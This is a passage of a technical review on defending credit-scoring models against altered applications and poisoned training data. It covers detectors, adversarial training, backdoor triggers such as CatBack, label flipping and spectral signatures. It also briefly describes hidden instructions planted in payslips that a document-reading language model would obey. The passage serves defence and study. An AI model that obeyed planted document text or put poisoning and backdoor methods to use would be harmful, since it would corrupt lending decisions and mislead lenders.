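A lender can also leave the verdict to a person and use software only to decide what the person should check. Renard, Laugel and colleagues (2018) proposed such a method in *Detecting Potential Local Adversarial Examples for Human-Interpretable Defense*. For each applicant, it draws 1,000 points that represent applications with the opposite decision. It finds where the decision flips along the line from the applicant to each point, then trains a small decision tree on records generated around those places. The lender asks for proof of the features that matter most in this tree, because altering them could most easily have changed the decision.

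The researchers tested this on the German Credit dataset, a small public collection of loan applications, with a random forest of 200 trees as the lender's model. They measured how closely the small tree matched the forest's decisions in each applicant's neighbourhood. The small tree did better than a single imitation of the whole forest when the neighbourhood was small, but the advantage disappeared as the neighbourhood grew. They did not measure how many altered applications a person would catch using the method.

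In their one worked case, changing an applicant's age from 47 to 46 turned a refusal into an approval. The method gave the credit amount an importance of 0.43, credit history 0.28 and age 0.10. Renard and colleagues say that an expert would check the age first, because it is the highest-ranked feature that a client could easily change. That is reasonable if the applicant is lying, but since age ranks only third, it relies on a judgement about who the attacker is. If the attacker were an intruder at a credit bureau, credit history would be the obvious thing to check.

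The method does not separate altered records from unaltered ones, since an honest 46-year-old with the same record would get the same list. Its strength is that it relies on evidence from outside the record, so an attacker has to forge that evidence too. The main drawback is the labour, since ten-minute checks on 50,000 approvals would take more than 8,000 hours. A lender could check only applicants just above the cutoff, but an attacker with enough access could then aim for a higher score.

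### Testing whether a record fits its decision

Automated tests can look for records that are unusual for the decision they received. Suppose an intruder makes a few small changes to the record of an applicant whom the lender would refuse, and the model now approves it. The record may still look ordinary among all applicants, because it closely resembles those of other refused applicants, but it may stand out when the lender compares it with the records of genuine approved applicants.

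In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) built two outlier detectors on this idea and trained a separate version of each for every possible decision. The first is an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags records that become separated from the rest after only a few splits. The second is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and rebuilds it. It flags records that it rebuilds badly because they differ from those it learned from.

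The three datasets cover Twitter users, intensive-care patients and video transmissions, not credit. Like credit data, though, they are tables of mixed features, and the models were tree ensembles. There were two broad kinds of attack. In a query attack, the attacker sends the model many variants of a record and learns from the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains an imitation model on similar data, alters a record until it fools the imitation, and sends it to the real model once.

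The isolation forest flagged all the altered Twitter records from one of the query attacks and 95% to 97% of the altered patient records, but at most about a quarter of the video records. It did much worse against transfer attacks that changed only the most important features, flagging fewer than 30% of the altered patient records and almost none of the video records. One likely reason is that the transfer attacks changed fewer features. On the Twitter data, they changed about 7 of 115 features per record, while the query attacks changed about 103.

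This is a problem for a lender that plans to combine outlier tests with query monitoring. The query attacks needed hundreds to more than 100,000 queries per record, which a monitor could notice, but the transfer attacks needed only one. However, the transfer attacks succeeded less often. On the patient data, those that targeted important features fooled the real model in 16% to 49% of attempts, compared with about 98% or more for the query attacks.

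The outlier tests also flagged between 0.07% and 4.99% of unaltered records, depending on the dataset and the decision. On the patient data the rate was a little over 3%. At that rate, a lender would get more than 3,000 false alarms per 100,000 unaltered applications.

Itzhakev and colleagues added a test based on SHAP values. For each decision, they recorded the lowest and highest SHAP value of every feature among genuine training records. An incoming record is suspect if any of its SHAP values falls outside that feature's range for the decision the record received. The test is meant to catch altered records that contain only ordinary values but get their result for an unusual reason.

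This test's detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%. For a random forest trained on the patient data, the test flagged at most 4% of the altered records from any attack. For one model on the video data, it flagged 0.4% of the records from one transfer attack and 90.3% from another, although the two attacks differed only in how they chose which features to change. A lender can't know in advance which kind of attack it will face, so a detection rate measured on one attack is a poor guide to how well the test will work.

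For a plain scorecard, the SHAP test adds nothing to a range test on the features, because both flag the same records. In the simplest version of the calculation, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the feature and its average. If the debt ratio has a weight of −4 and an average of 0.35, a ratio of 0.13 has a SHAP value of −4 × (0.13 − 0.35), or 0.88. This is only the debt ratio on another scale. In a tree ensemble, a feature's SHAP value also depends on the other features, so the test can detect unusual combinations of values.

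### Detectors trained on altered transactions

A lender can also train a detector on examples of altered records. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach for models that read a customer's card and account transactions. The credit data covered 332,216 clients and recorded who had defaulted. The attacker could not see the bank's model and worked with a substitute trained on separate data.

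Some of the attacks only added transactions to the end of a customer's history. In the most effective of these, adding six purchases to histories that averaged 268 transactions left only 44% of the model's predictions intact. On one of the study's other datasets, the size of the purchases made no consistent difference to the attack's success, so a monitor that looks for unusually large payments might not help.

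The detector was a neural network that read a transaction history and classified it as genuine or altered. The researchers tested it on equal numbers of both. For the credit data, its accuracy was:

- 100%, after rounding, for the six-purchase attack
- 98.8% for an attack that added transactions drawn from a model of genuine histories
- 95.3% for an attack that replaced existing transactions with ones chosen to mislead the scoring model
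- 42.2% for an attack that replaced existing transactions with ones drawn from the model of genuine histories

The last figure is worse than chance. The six-purchase attack was easy to recognise because it repeated the same few types of purchase. Transactions drawn from a model of genuine histories look ordinary, and when they replace old ones, they are not all at the end of the history, where the detector can learn to find them.

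On the credit data, the attack that was hardest to detect was also the weakest, and on average it barely changed the model's confidence. But the same attack was both strong and hard to detect on a dataset for predicting customers' ages, where it cut the model's accuracy from 66% to 29% and the detector was right only 62% of the time.

Fursov and colleagues regard attacks that add transactions as the more realistic kind, and were reassured that the detector caught them. An account holder or a card thief can add purchases but can't rewrite old ones. An intruder who can write to the bank's transaction database can do both, so the detector's poor result matters more for outside attacks than its good ones. Even at 98.8% accuracy, the detector would flag about 1,200 of every 100,000 honest customers if its error rate were the same for genuine and altered histories.

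### Sending suspect records to a hardened model

False alarms matter less if nobody has to investigate them. In *Explaining to defend*, Straus, Andreev and colleagues (2025) used SHAP values to decide which of two models should score an application. They studied peer-to-peer lending, in which a website matches borrowers with people who fund their loans. One model had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, which made it more resistant to altered inputs but slightly less accurate on honest ones. A switch examined each application's SHAP values and sent applications that looked altered to the adversarially trained model.

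The switch raised the ROC AUC on honest data by 0.0541 compared with using the hardened model for everyone, and kept the same resistance to attack. ROC AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good loan above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The system therefore ranked about five more of every hundred such pairs correctly.

The design suits rare attacks. If the switch wrongly flags an honest applicant, the only harm is that a slightly less accurate model scores them. But if it misses an altered application, the less attack-resistant model scores it. The equal resistance to attack suggests that the switch rarely missed alterations in the experiment, but the gain of 0.0541 describes the whole system and can't be converted into a detection rate. If the lender counts the applications sent to the hardened model, a sudden rise could be the first sign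 of an attack.

The possible gain from a switch depends on how much the hardening reduces accuracy, and a later study found that the reduction can be very small.

### How well hardening carries over to other attacks

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested whether a model trained to resist one attack also resists others. They used logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (a neural network that weighs features against one another) on about 396,000 loans from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender. The attacker was the applicant, who could change income, debt ratio, loan purpose, postcode, and the balance and utilisation of revolving credit such as cards.

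They altered records in four ways. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves each feature by a fixed amount in the direction that most helps the attacker. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same in many small steps. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that flips the decision. Salt-and-pepper noise sets random features to extreme values, without aiming for a particular result. To harden a model, the researchers trained it on 80% ordinary and 20% altered records.

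The table gives the ROC AUC of the transformer. The PGD results are almost the same as those for FGSM.

| Training | Honest records | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| Hardened with FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| Hardened with salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Hardened with a mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

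Training with FGSM helped greatly against FGSM, somewhat against DeepFool and not at all against salt-and-pepper noise. Training with noise did not help against the other attacks. Training with the mixture gave the best balance, and Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend it when a lender does not know how an attacker will behave. They found broadly the same pattern in data from Prosper, another peer-to-peer lender.

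The figure of 0.980 looks too high, because it means the hardened model ranked attacked records better than honest ones. The researchers explain that FGSM shifts features by a fixed amount and that the model learned to recognise the shift. The detailed results support this. Under FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, each model classified the same share of good loans correctly as it did on honest data, which suggests that these attacks changed only the records of people who later defaulted. If so, any sign of alteration would have identified a defaulter. An attacker who used shifts of another size might not leave the same sign.

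The poor transfer to salt-and-pepper noise is less worrying because an attacker who wants a loan has little reason to set values at random. Such noise is closer to a software fault or vandalism. DeepFool is the more relevant test because its changes are small and deliberate. It cut the share of defaults caught by the ordinary transformer from 76% to 51%. After FGSM training, the transformer caught 65% of defaults under the same attack.

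For the neural network, the same training had the opposite effect on this measure. Under DeepFool, the ordinary network caught 75% of defaults and the FGSM-hardened one caught 63%, even though the hardened network's ROC AUC was slightly higher. Part of the reason is that the hardened network classified fewer borrowers as likely defaulters. On honest records, it caught 68% of defaults, compared with 77% before hardening. A lender that hardens a model should therefore reset the cutoff and check how many defaults the model misses.

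In this study, hardening lowered ROC AUC on unaltered data by at most about 0.006 for any of the three models. In the experiment by Straus and colleagues, it lowered ROC AUC by at least 0.054, a loss the switch was meant to recover. The smaller loss in this study may reflect the restriction to a few mutable features, but the two experiments differ in other ways too. Where the loss is this small, a lender could use the hardened model for everyone.

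The alterations did not have to satisfy every domain constraint, so a simple check might catch some of these attacks. A student project at Aalborg University, *Security and Robustness of Automated Credit Decision Algorithms*, also gives reason for caution about retraining. XGBoost, a popular tree ensemble, was more accurate than logistic regression but much easier to fool. Retraining reduced this weakness but did not remove it.

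### Loan descriptions and documents

Some lenders and researchers also use text, such as the descriptions that borrowers on peer-to-peer sites can write to explain why they want a loan. *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models* (2024) shows how BERT, a language model, can turn such a description into a risk score, which the lending model then uses as an additional feature. A domain constraint can't check much in free text, because a genuine description doesn't have to satisfy any formula.

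Schwab and Kriebel (2026), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, found that small wording changes in loan descriptions could substantially change a model's output, even when the meaning stayed the same. They tested two remedies. Adversarial training made the model more robust without making its predictions worse. Topic modelling replaces the text with a summary of the subjects it covers, such as debt consolidation or home repairs, so swapping one synonym for another should affect the output much less.

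Both remedies reduce the effect of an altered text, but neither alerts the lender to it. To detect alterations, a lender could score several paraphrases of each description and flag descriptions whose scores vary widely. The lender would need to test this on honest borrowers first, since a sensitive model may also give unstable scores to genuine descriptions.

When a language model processes documents directly, a payslip or bank statement can contain text that a human reader would not notice but the model treats as an instruction. An outsider who can replace a stored document could add such text without changing any number in the applicant's record. Lenders can compare the text that software extracts from a file with what is visible on the page. They can also use the language model only to copy out figures, check those figures against another source, and make the decision with a separate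 model that does not receive the document.

### Attackers who know the detector

The detection rates above mostly come from tests against attackers who ignored the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, showed how misleading such rates can be. They tested ten published methods for detecting altered images against three kinds of attacker. The first did not know a detector existed, the second knew how it worked but had no copy of it, and the third knew everything about it.

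Six of the ten methods were significantly less effective than their inventors believed, even against an attacker who did not know about the detector. All ten failed once the attack took the detector into account. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

Like the transaction detector of Fursov and colleagues, two of the methods train a neural network on genuine and altered examples. On images of handwritten digits, they caught about 98% of the alterations made by an attacker who did not know about them. Carlini and Wagner then searched for images that would fool both the model and the detector. They succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger on average. On small colour photographs, the two methods did badly even against an attacker who did not know about them, and catching 70% of the alterations meant flagging 40% of the genuine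 photographs.

Credit data may be harder to attack than images, because an applicant can change only a few features and must respect the domain constraints, while someone attacking an image can change every pixel slightly. The overdraft search succeeded from only 8.45% of its starting points, which shows that such limits help, but they help much less against an intruder who can write to the database. The problem also extends beyond the ten methods, since Florian Tramèr later proved a close link between detecting altered inputs and classifying them correctly, which a later section explains.

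Among the credit studies described here, Ghamizi and colleagues came closest to testing an adaptive attacker. Their search adapted to constraint checks by taking the constraints into account, and it defeated those checks but failed against the retrained model. Their proposed alarm relies on disagreement between the two models. To avoid setting it off, an attacker has to find a request that the retrained model approves, and the search found none. They did not try a different kind of search on the retrained model.

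The other credit experiments are weaker tests of detection against an attacker who adapts to the defence. Renard and colleagues examined only one altered record. Fursov and colleagues attacked the scoring model and then trained a detector to recognise those attacks. Niewzwaag and colleagues tested their models on sets of altered records, and their ROC AUC of 0.98 would be surprising if the attack had adapted to the hardened model. The abstracts of Straus and colleagues and of Schwab and Kriebel report resistance to attack but do not mention an attacker who knew about the defence.

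A lender can run the missing test on its own system. It would give a test team a copy of the detector and let the team change any feature an intruder might reach. The lender would fix the false-positive rate at a level its staff can handle and count how many altered applications the detector misses.

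## Experiments on detecting poisoned training data

Poisoned training data changes the model, so it can affect every later decision until the lender notices and retrains on clean records, whereas an altered application changes only one decision. Simple tests for poisoned records catch careless attacks. Spectral signatures, a more elaborate test, looked useful on loan data in a 2023 study but failed in most trials against an attack published in 2025. Researchers have tested checks on where each record came from much less, although these could catch some attacks that statistical tests miss.

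### How false records reach a training set

Each training record combines the application and bureau data from the day of the decision with a label, "repaid" or "defaulted", which the lender later adds from its loan accounts. An intruder in the loan database can change labels, edit stored features or invent whole loans. Someone who feeds false histories to a bureau, as the New Jersey fraudsters did, can corrupt the features without breaking into any system. An outsider can also plant correctly labelled records by taking out small loans with an unusual set of details and repaying them.

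An attacker may not need access to the central database. In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, a study of insurance models, Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) point out that a dishonest broker or one poorly protected branch might supply enough false records for an attack. Lenders that take applications through brokers and branches have the same weakness.

A toy dataset shows how different kinds of poisoning affect a model. Suppose a lender trains a small decision tree on 1,000 past loans. Of the 800 borrowers with a debt ratio of 0.35 or less, 760 repaid and 40 defaulted. Of the 200 with a higher ratio, 80 repaid and 120 defaulted. The tree predicts repayment for the low-debt group and default for the high-debt group. On unpoisoned loans with the same proportions, it is right 88% of the time and catches 75% of defaults.

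Suppose an intruder changes 21 of the 120 high-debt defaults to "repaid". The high-debt group then seems to contain 101 good loans and 99 bad ones, so the retrained tree approves everyone. Adding 41 invented high-debt borrowers who repaid would have the same effect, because good loans would then outnumber bad ones 121 to 120.

To plant a backdoor, the intruder instead adds 20 invented high-debt loans, all marked "repaid", with job code 47 and a loan amount of €7,350. No genuine record has this combination of job code and amount. Defaults still outnumber repayments in the high-debt group by 120 to 100, but the tree can add a branch for the combination, because all 20 loans with it are marked "repaid".

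| Training data | Accuracy on honest loans | Defaults caught | High-debt applicant without the trigger | High-debt applicant with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 88% | 75% | Refused | Refused |
| 21 false labels | 84% | 0% | Approved | Approved |
| 41 false records | 84% | 0% | Approved | Approved |
| 20 records with a trigger | 88% | 75% | Refused | Approved |

The backdoor leaves accuracy at 88% because no genuine loan reaches the new branch. A lender that tested the retrained tree on genuine past loans would therefore see the results it expected.

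### How many false labels it takes

An attacker who knows which application to help can succeed with a single false label. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, copied a chosen record into the data with the wrong label and checked whether the model then got the original wrong. The main targets were tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that read a table of labelled past records each time they make a prediction and so need no training on a lender's own data. Across 30 public datasets, one mislabelled copy among at most 2,400 records changed the model's prediction for 53% of the chosen records that one such model had originally got right, and for 65% with another. Three copies changed almost all of these predictions. Copies with the true label had almost no effect, and the mislabelled copies hardly changed accuracy on other records.

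CatBoost, a boosted-tree ensemble (which adds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it), was as easy to mislead as the foundation models. A random forest almost always gave the wrong answer, and a logistic regression hardly ever did. The usual design of a random forest probably explains its weakness. Each tree trains on a random sample that includes any given record about 63% of the time. A fully grown tree trained on the false copy will repeat its label, so most of the trees will give the wrong answer.

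However, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for attacks that corrupt many labels at once, so a scorecard is not safer in general. On images of handwritten digits, logistic regression lost 7 percentage points of accuracy when 20% of the labels were wrong, and linear models were affected much more than a random forest. The two results are compatible because a scorecard fits one set of weights to all the records. A single false label barely changes those weights, but thousands change them for every applicant. A forest relies on the records most like the applicant, and combining its many trees can reduce the effect of scattered errors.

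Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, calculated how many labels an attacker, such as a loan applicant who wants approval, would have to change to reverse one chosen decision of a linear model. For some of their 15 datasets, the average was as low as 3% of the labels, and in one case changing the labels of two handwritten digits among thousands was enough. They proved that finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large dataset. Their tool therefore computes a lower and an upper limit for the minimum. For the lower limit, it splits the data into small parts, solves each part exactly and adds up the answers.

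A lender could use such a tool to find decisions that depend on few labels, but it measures exposure and can't tell whether an attack has happened. It may also make loan data look safer than they are, because the definition requires a linear rule that fits every label after the changes. Borrowers with similar records often have different outcomes, so some of the counted changes would only remove these genuine differences, which an attacker doesn't need to do.

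Researchers have studied tree ensembles less. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) presents an attack designed specifically for them. It looks for the labels whose reversal would do the most damage, and saves time by regrowing only the part of a tree that each change affects. The attacker knows the training data and all the model's settings. The researchers tested the attack on small random forests of up to 15 trees, using four datasets, none of them from lending, and let it reverse 10% of the labels.

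They also tested two defences. Nearest-neighbour relabelling compares each record with the 4 to 12 records most like it and, if enough of them share a label, gives the record that label. Bagging trains 5 to 40 separate models on small parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. The table shows the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found and is 1 for a perfect model.

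| Dataset | Clean labels | Poisoned, no defence | Relabelling | Bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Both defences recovered some of the loss, but neither recovered nearly all of it except on the easy breast cancer data. Relabelling would also work badly for lenders. In the toy dataset, 95% of low-debt borrowers repaid, so almost every genuine default in that group has neighbours who repaid, and the method would wrongly relabel it as a good loan. Bagging doesn't have this problem. If the models are trained on parts of the data that don't overlap, three poisoned records can influence at most three of 40 models, which wouldn't change the result of a 24 to 16 vote.

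Reversing 10% of the labels is a strange amount to test on loan data, because if 4% of borrowers default, an intruder could erase every default by changing 4% of the labels. The lender could easily detect that by comparing the number of defaults in the training set with the number in its accounts, but this check would miss an attack that changed equal numbers of labels in each direction. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment by Kure and colleagues that randomly swapped labels between fraudulent and honest insurance claims, keeping the totals the same. Corrupting 5% of the labels cut the share of frauds that the model caught from 88% to 47%. Calzavara and colleagues, by contrast, left random changes out of their comparison because such changes did so little damage. The difference may arise because fraud, like default, is rare, so swapping a small share of all labels can corrupt a large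 share of the fraud cases.

### Backdoors in loan and insurance models

Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, ran the experiment most relevant to lenders. One of their datasets held 589,000 loans with 68 features. They set one to three features of some training records to chosen values (the trigger), gave those records a target label and trained three transformer models on this data. They then added the trigger to new records and counted how often the models predicted the target label.

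When the trigger was a rare combination of three common values, poisoning up to 3% of the training records raised the success rate to nearly 100% on the loan data, while accuracy on clean loans stayed very close to its normal 66% to 67%. XGBoost, the tree ensemble, was vulnerable too. Three per cent of 589,000 records is about 17,700, far more than an outsider could plant through the application form, but it may be feasible for someone who can write to the database. Triggers with abnormal values needed fewer poisoned records. For one transformer trained on forest-cover data, 37 records, or 0.01% of the training set, were enough.

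Pleiter and colleagues also tried an attack that changes no labels and puts the trigger only into records that already have the label the attacker wants. On the loan data, this attack worked roughly as well but needed about twice the poisoning rate. A lender that protects its repayment labels but not its stored applications would therefore still be at risk.

The CatBack attack (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) is harder to spot. It uses a single set of shifts that pushes a record towards the class the attacker wants while keeping its values close to common ones. It also converts categories, such as type of job, into numbers so that the shifts can cover them. Because the same shifts are applied to records with different starting values, the poisoned records do not all share one odd combination.

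With 1% of the training data poisoned, CatBack succeeded in about 99% of attempts against XGBoost on census income data and about 94% on data from a bank's marketing campaign. The researchers had computed the attack's shifts on a different model, so the attacker didn't need a copy of the victim's. Google's automated training service also learned the backdoor from data with 2% poisoned records, and it gave no warning. The attack then succeeded at least about 97% of the time on all five datasets, none of which contains loan applications.

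Tree models have been known to be vulnerable for longer. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) reports that poisoning 0.25% of the training data made a boosted-tree model worse than random guessing on malware that contained the trigger, while the model still performed well on other files.

The number of records an attacker needs still varies enormously, as Kühlem and colleagues found with two kinds of insurance model. One predicted the size of a customer's health claims, and the other flagged fraudulent vehicle claims. They trained a neural network and a boosted-tree ensemble for each task. They chose patterns, such as a particular combination of illness, city and job, and added training records with the pattern and a false result.

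A single false record among about 11,000 halved the claim that both the network and the trees predicted for an identical customer. After a few more false records, predictions also fell for other customers with the same pattern. The fraud models were much harder to poison. Most attacks needed at least 200 identical records, in a training set of 12,335, before the model accepted even an exact copy of the false claim. In one case the network accepted it after 40, probably because the false claim named a make of car that appeared only three times in the training data. When the researchers varied the other details so that the records were not obvious duplicates, no attack worked on the fraud trees, even with 1,000 false records.

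One possible reason the fraud models were harder to attack is that their data had more features and fewer rare values that could serve as a trigger. The fraud models were also simpler. Kühlem and colleagues found that making the fraud trees much more complex made them far easier to attack, while simplifying the claims trees made those more resistant. Another possible reason is that the fraud models readily flagged claims as fraudulent. The tree model flagged 44% of honest claims, so an attacker had to change its output a lot to make a claim look honest.

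Credit scoring models, like the fraud model, separate two outcomes, but that alone doesn't make them resistant. The finding that rare values and needless complexity help the attacker is more useful. A lender can merge job codes that occur only a few times, and it can drop outsider-controlled features that add little accuracy, as Kühlem and colleagues suggest.

### Checking where records came from

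A source check tests whether each training record is the one the lender originally stored and whether a trustworthy system supplied it. When the lender makes a credit decision, its software computes a fingerprint of the record, a short code that changes if anyone edits the data, and stores it in a system that users of the loan database cannot write to. Before training, the software computes the codes again and looks for records that have changed or have no code. It also compares each "repaid" label with the payments received, and counts the records from each branch, broker and data feed to find any that supplied an unusual number.

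In the toy example, this source check would expose all three attacks, because the 21 borrowers with false labels never paid and the invented loans have neither fingerprints nor payments. The check needs no assumption about what the attacker's records look like. It fails if the intruder can also write to the fingerprint store, or if the data were already false when they arrived. For example, a false bureau history from the normal feed gets a valid fingerprint. The check also misses an outsider who really repays a few odd loans, because those records are genuine. None of the experiments described here measured how many poisoned records a source check would catch in practice.

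Duplicates are easy to look for, and Alparslan notes that a search for copies of the current application would find the attack on foundation models. But duplicates also occur without an attack. In 4 of Alparslan's 30 datasets, some test records already had exact copies among the training records, and one had 708. Deleting duplicates from the training set may not help much, because it leaves one copy of each record, and one copy was enough to halve a predicted claim in the insurance study.

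With a foundation model, the intruder can delete the false record as soon as the decision is made. Alparslan therefore recommends that the lender be able to trace each prediction to the data behind it, control who can write to those data, and check them when making the prediction. A lender that keeps only the current version of the table would no longer have the false record to investigate.

Knowing where each record came from also helps a lender repair a poisoned model. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) describes a way to add records to a trained boosted-tree model, or remove their influence, without retraining it from scratch. Adding records with a trigger produced a backdoor that worked every time. Deleting the same records reduced the attack's success rate to that of a clean model. The lender has to know which records to delete, and it can look them up by source if it has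 traced the attack to one branch or one stolen account.

### Outlier tests

The simplest outlier test checks whether each value falls within its normal range. It would catch the trigger in which Pleiter and colleagues set a feature 10% beyond the range of the genuine data, but it would miss their triggers made of common values.

Tests that examine whole records did very badly against CatBack. Tajalli and colleagues applied an isolation forest, the random-splitting method described earlier, to income data in which 520 of 26,048 records were poisoned. It flagged 520 records, none of which were poisoned. Picking 520 records at random would have found about ten poisoned ones. The result is consistent with the attack's design, because CatBack moves records towards common values and an isolation forest flags uncommon ones.

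They also tried DBSCAN, which groups records that have many close neighbours and flags those left outside every group. It caught 94 of the 520 poisoned records, or 18%, but wrongly flagged 56% of the clean ones. On forest-cover data, it caught 23% of the poisoned records and wrongly flagged 14% of the clean ones. The isolation forest again found no poisoned records.

Such tests can also miss poisoned records that resemble one another. If an intruder adds 20 nearly identical loans, each has 19 close neighbours and may look like part of a normal group. A lender can search for suspicious groups instead. In the toy dataset, 40% of high-debt borrowers repaid, so the chance that all 20 in a group would repay is 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million. Even if the lender searched 500,000 combinations of job code and amount, it would not expect to find such a group by accident. For a group of five, the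 chance is about 1%, so a wide search would turn up many legitimate groups. The search would probably miss CatBack, because its records share no single combination.

### Rejecting records that worsen a test

Another method measures how new records affect the model. The lender sets aside loan records it trusts, then trains the model with and without a new record or batch of records. If adding them makes predictions on the trusted loans clearly worse, the lender rejects them. Calzavara and colleagues mention this type of defence but do not test it.

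In the toy example, a lender that tested the 21 false labels one at a time would accept the first 20, because no decision changes until the 21st is added. Testing all 21 as a batch would show accuracy falling from 88% to 84%. Batches from one branch or one week make more sense than random ones, because an attacker's records are likely to arrive together.

The method tests the model on honest loans, so it can reveal an attack only if the attack worsens the model's results on those loans. It can't find the backdoor in the toy dataset, because that backdoor leaves accuracy unchanged. The experiments suggest that this is a general weakness. Kühlem and colleagues added up to 1,000 false records to their fraud data, about 8% of the original training set, and saw no change in precision or in the share of frauds caught. Accuracy on clean data also stayed almost the same in most of the tests by Pleiter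 and colleagues and by Tajalli and colleagues.

Slow attacks are also hard to detect. Zeng and colleagues describe work by Zhan and colleagues (2024) in which an attacker added a few false records each time a model was updated. On artificial data, the error rate was 0.21% after five rounds, 0.73% after ten and 30% after fifteen. A lender that compared each new model only with the previous one might accept all the early updates. It should also compare new models with an older, trusted one, using a set of loans that the intruder can't access.

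### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed looking at how a trained neural network represents each record internally. They reasoned that the network will amplify a trigger because it is a very strong clue to the label. Poisoned records that look ordinary in the raw data may therefore be distinguishable from clean ones in the network's later layers.

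The lender first trains a network on the suspect data. For all the records with one label, it saves the numbers that a late layer produces. Record $i$ then has a list of numbers $r_i$, and $\bar r$ is the average list. The lender finds $v$, the direction in which the lists vary most, and gives each record the score

$$\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

A record's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction. If the lender believes that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the records is poisoned, it removes the share $1.5\,\varepsilon$ with the highest scores. It does this for each label and then trains a new network on the remaining records.

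Suppose that 98 honest records lie between −1 and 1 along $v$, with an average of 0, and two poisoned ones lie at 8. The average of all 100 records is 0.16. Honest records score at most about 1.3, while the poisoned ones score about 61 each. With $\varepsilon$ at 2%, the lender removes three records, including both poisoned ones.

This worked well on a standard set of small photographs. Tran and colleagues poisoned 5% or 10% of the images with one label. In the worst reported run for their main network with 250 poisoned images, 57 remained after the removal, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74% to 2% after retraining. In many runs, no poisoned images remained. The same calculation failed on the raw images, so the method needs the representation from the network's internal layers. Scorecards and tree ensembles have no such layers, so a lender that uses them would have to train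 a neural network on the same data just to run the test. It is unclear how well that would work.

The method also removes the same share of records whether or not anyone has attacked, so the number removed does not indicate an attack. With 100,000 training records and $\varepsilon$ at 2%, it would remove 3,000, of which at least 1,000 would be honest. If the data were clean, all 3,000 would be honest. The honest records removed would tend to be unusual ones, and a model trained without them may score applicants with similar records less well.

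### Why CatBack escaped when earlier triggers did not

Pleiter and colleagues found spectral signatures the most effective of the defences they tried. In most cases, including the loan data, plots of the method's scores showed the poisoned records clearly separate from the clean ones. Tajalli and colleagues, all three of whom had worked on that earlier study, found that the method failed to detect or remove CatBack's poisoned records in more than 75% of cases, even though they had chosen conditions that favoured the defender, with strong shifts and a detector that knew the true poisoning rate.

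The difference is probably due mainly to the trigger. The 2023 attacks gave every poisoned record the same values in one to three features. A network can learn that shared pattern as a separate signal, which moves all the poisoned records in one direction. CatBack makes each poisoned record as a whole resemble the target class, so a separate signal is less necessary.

The mathematics behind the method shows why this matters. Tran and colleagues proved that it can separate the two groups reliably if

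$$\lVert \mu_{\text{honest}} - \mu_{\text{poisoned}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where the left side is the squared distance between the groups' averages and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. With 10% of the records poisoned, the averages must be at least 7.7σ apart for the guarantee to hold. At 2%, the figure is 17.3σ. The method can work at shorter distances, but an attacker who moves the poisoned records closer to the honest ones, or uses fewer of them, makes it less likely to.

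In the earlier study, Pleiter and colleagues tried an adaptive attacker who used the values most common among records of the target class instead of those most common overall. The poisoned records then looked more like honest ones with the same label, and spectral signatures mostly failed to separate them. In the forest-cover data the poisoned records remained visible, but a clean class produced a similar pattern, so a lender who saw such a result could easily blame the wrong records.

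The two studies also measured different things. Pleiter and colleagues tested one model, TabNet, and gave no detection rate. They judged the result from plots on which they knew which records were poisoned, whereas a lender would have to choose a cutoff without knowing. Tajalli and colleagues carried out the removal on several models and datasets and counted how often it failed. This stricter test may explain some of the gap between the studies. Spectral signatures did find most of CatBack's poisoned records in the bank marketing data, the smallest dataset, where the attack needed larger shifts to work.

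The two studies can be compared more closely on fine-pruning, which switches off the neurons that respond least to clean data and then trains the network a little more on clean records. Both tested it on the same type of transformer with forest-cover data, though with different settings. In the 2023 study, fine-pruning cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 4.2%. Against CatBack, the success rate was still 98.7% after fine-pruning, and the model's accuracy fell from about 96% to 79%. Fine-pruning worked better against CatBack on some smaller datasets, cutting the success rate to about 25% on the income data. Neural Cleanse, which searches a trained network for a small change that makes it put every record in one class, detected none of CatBack's backdoors.

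## Tests for changes to the model itself

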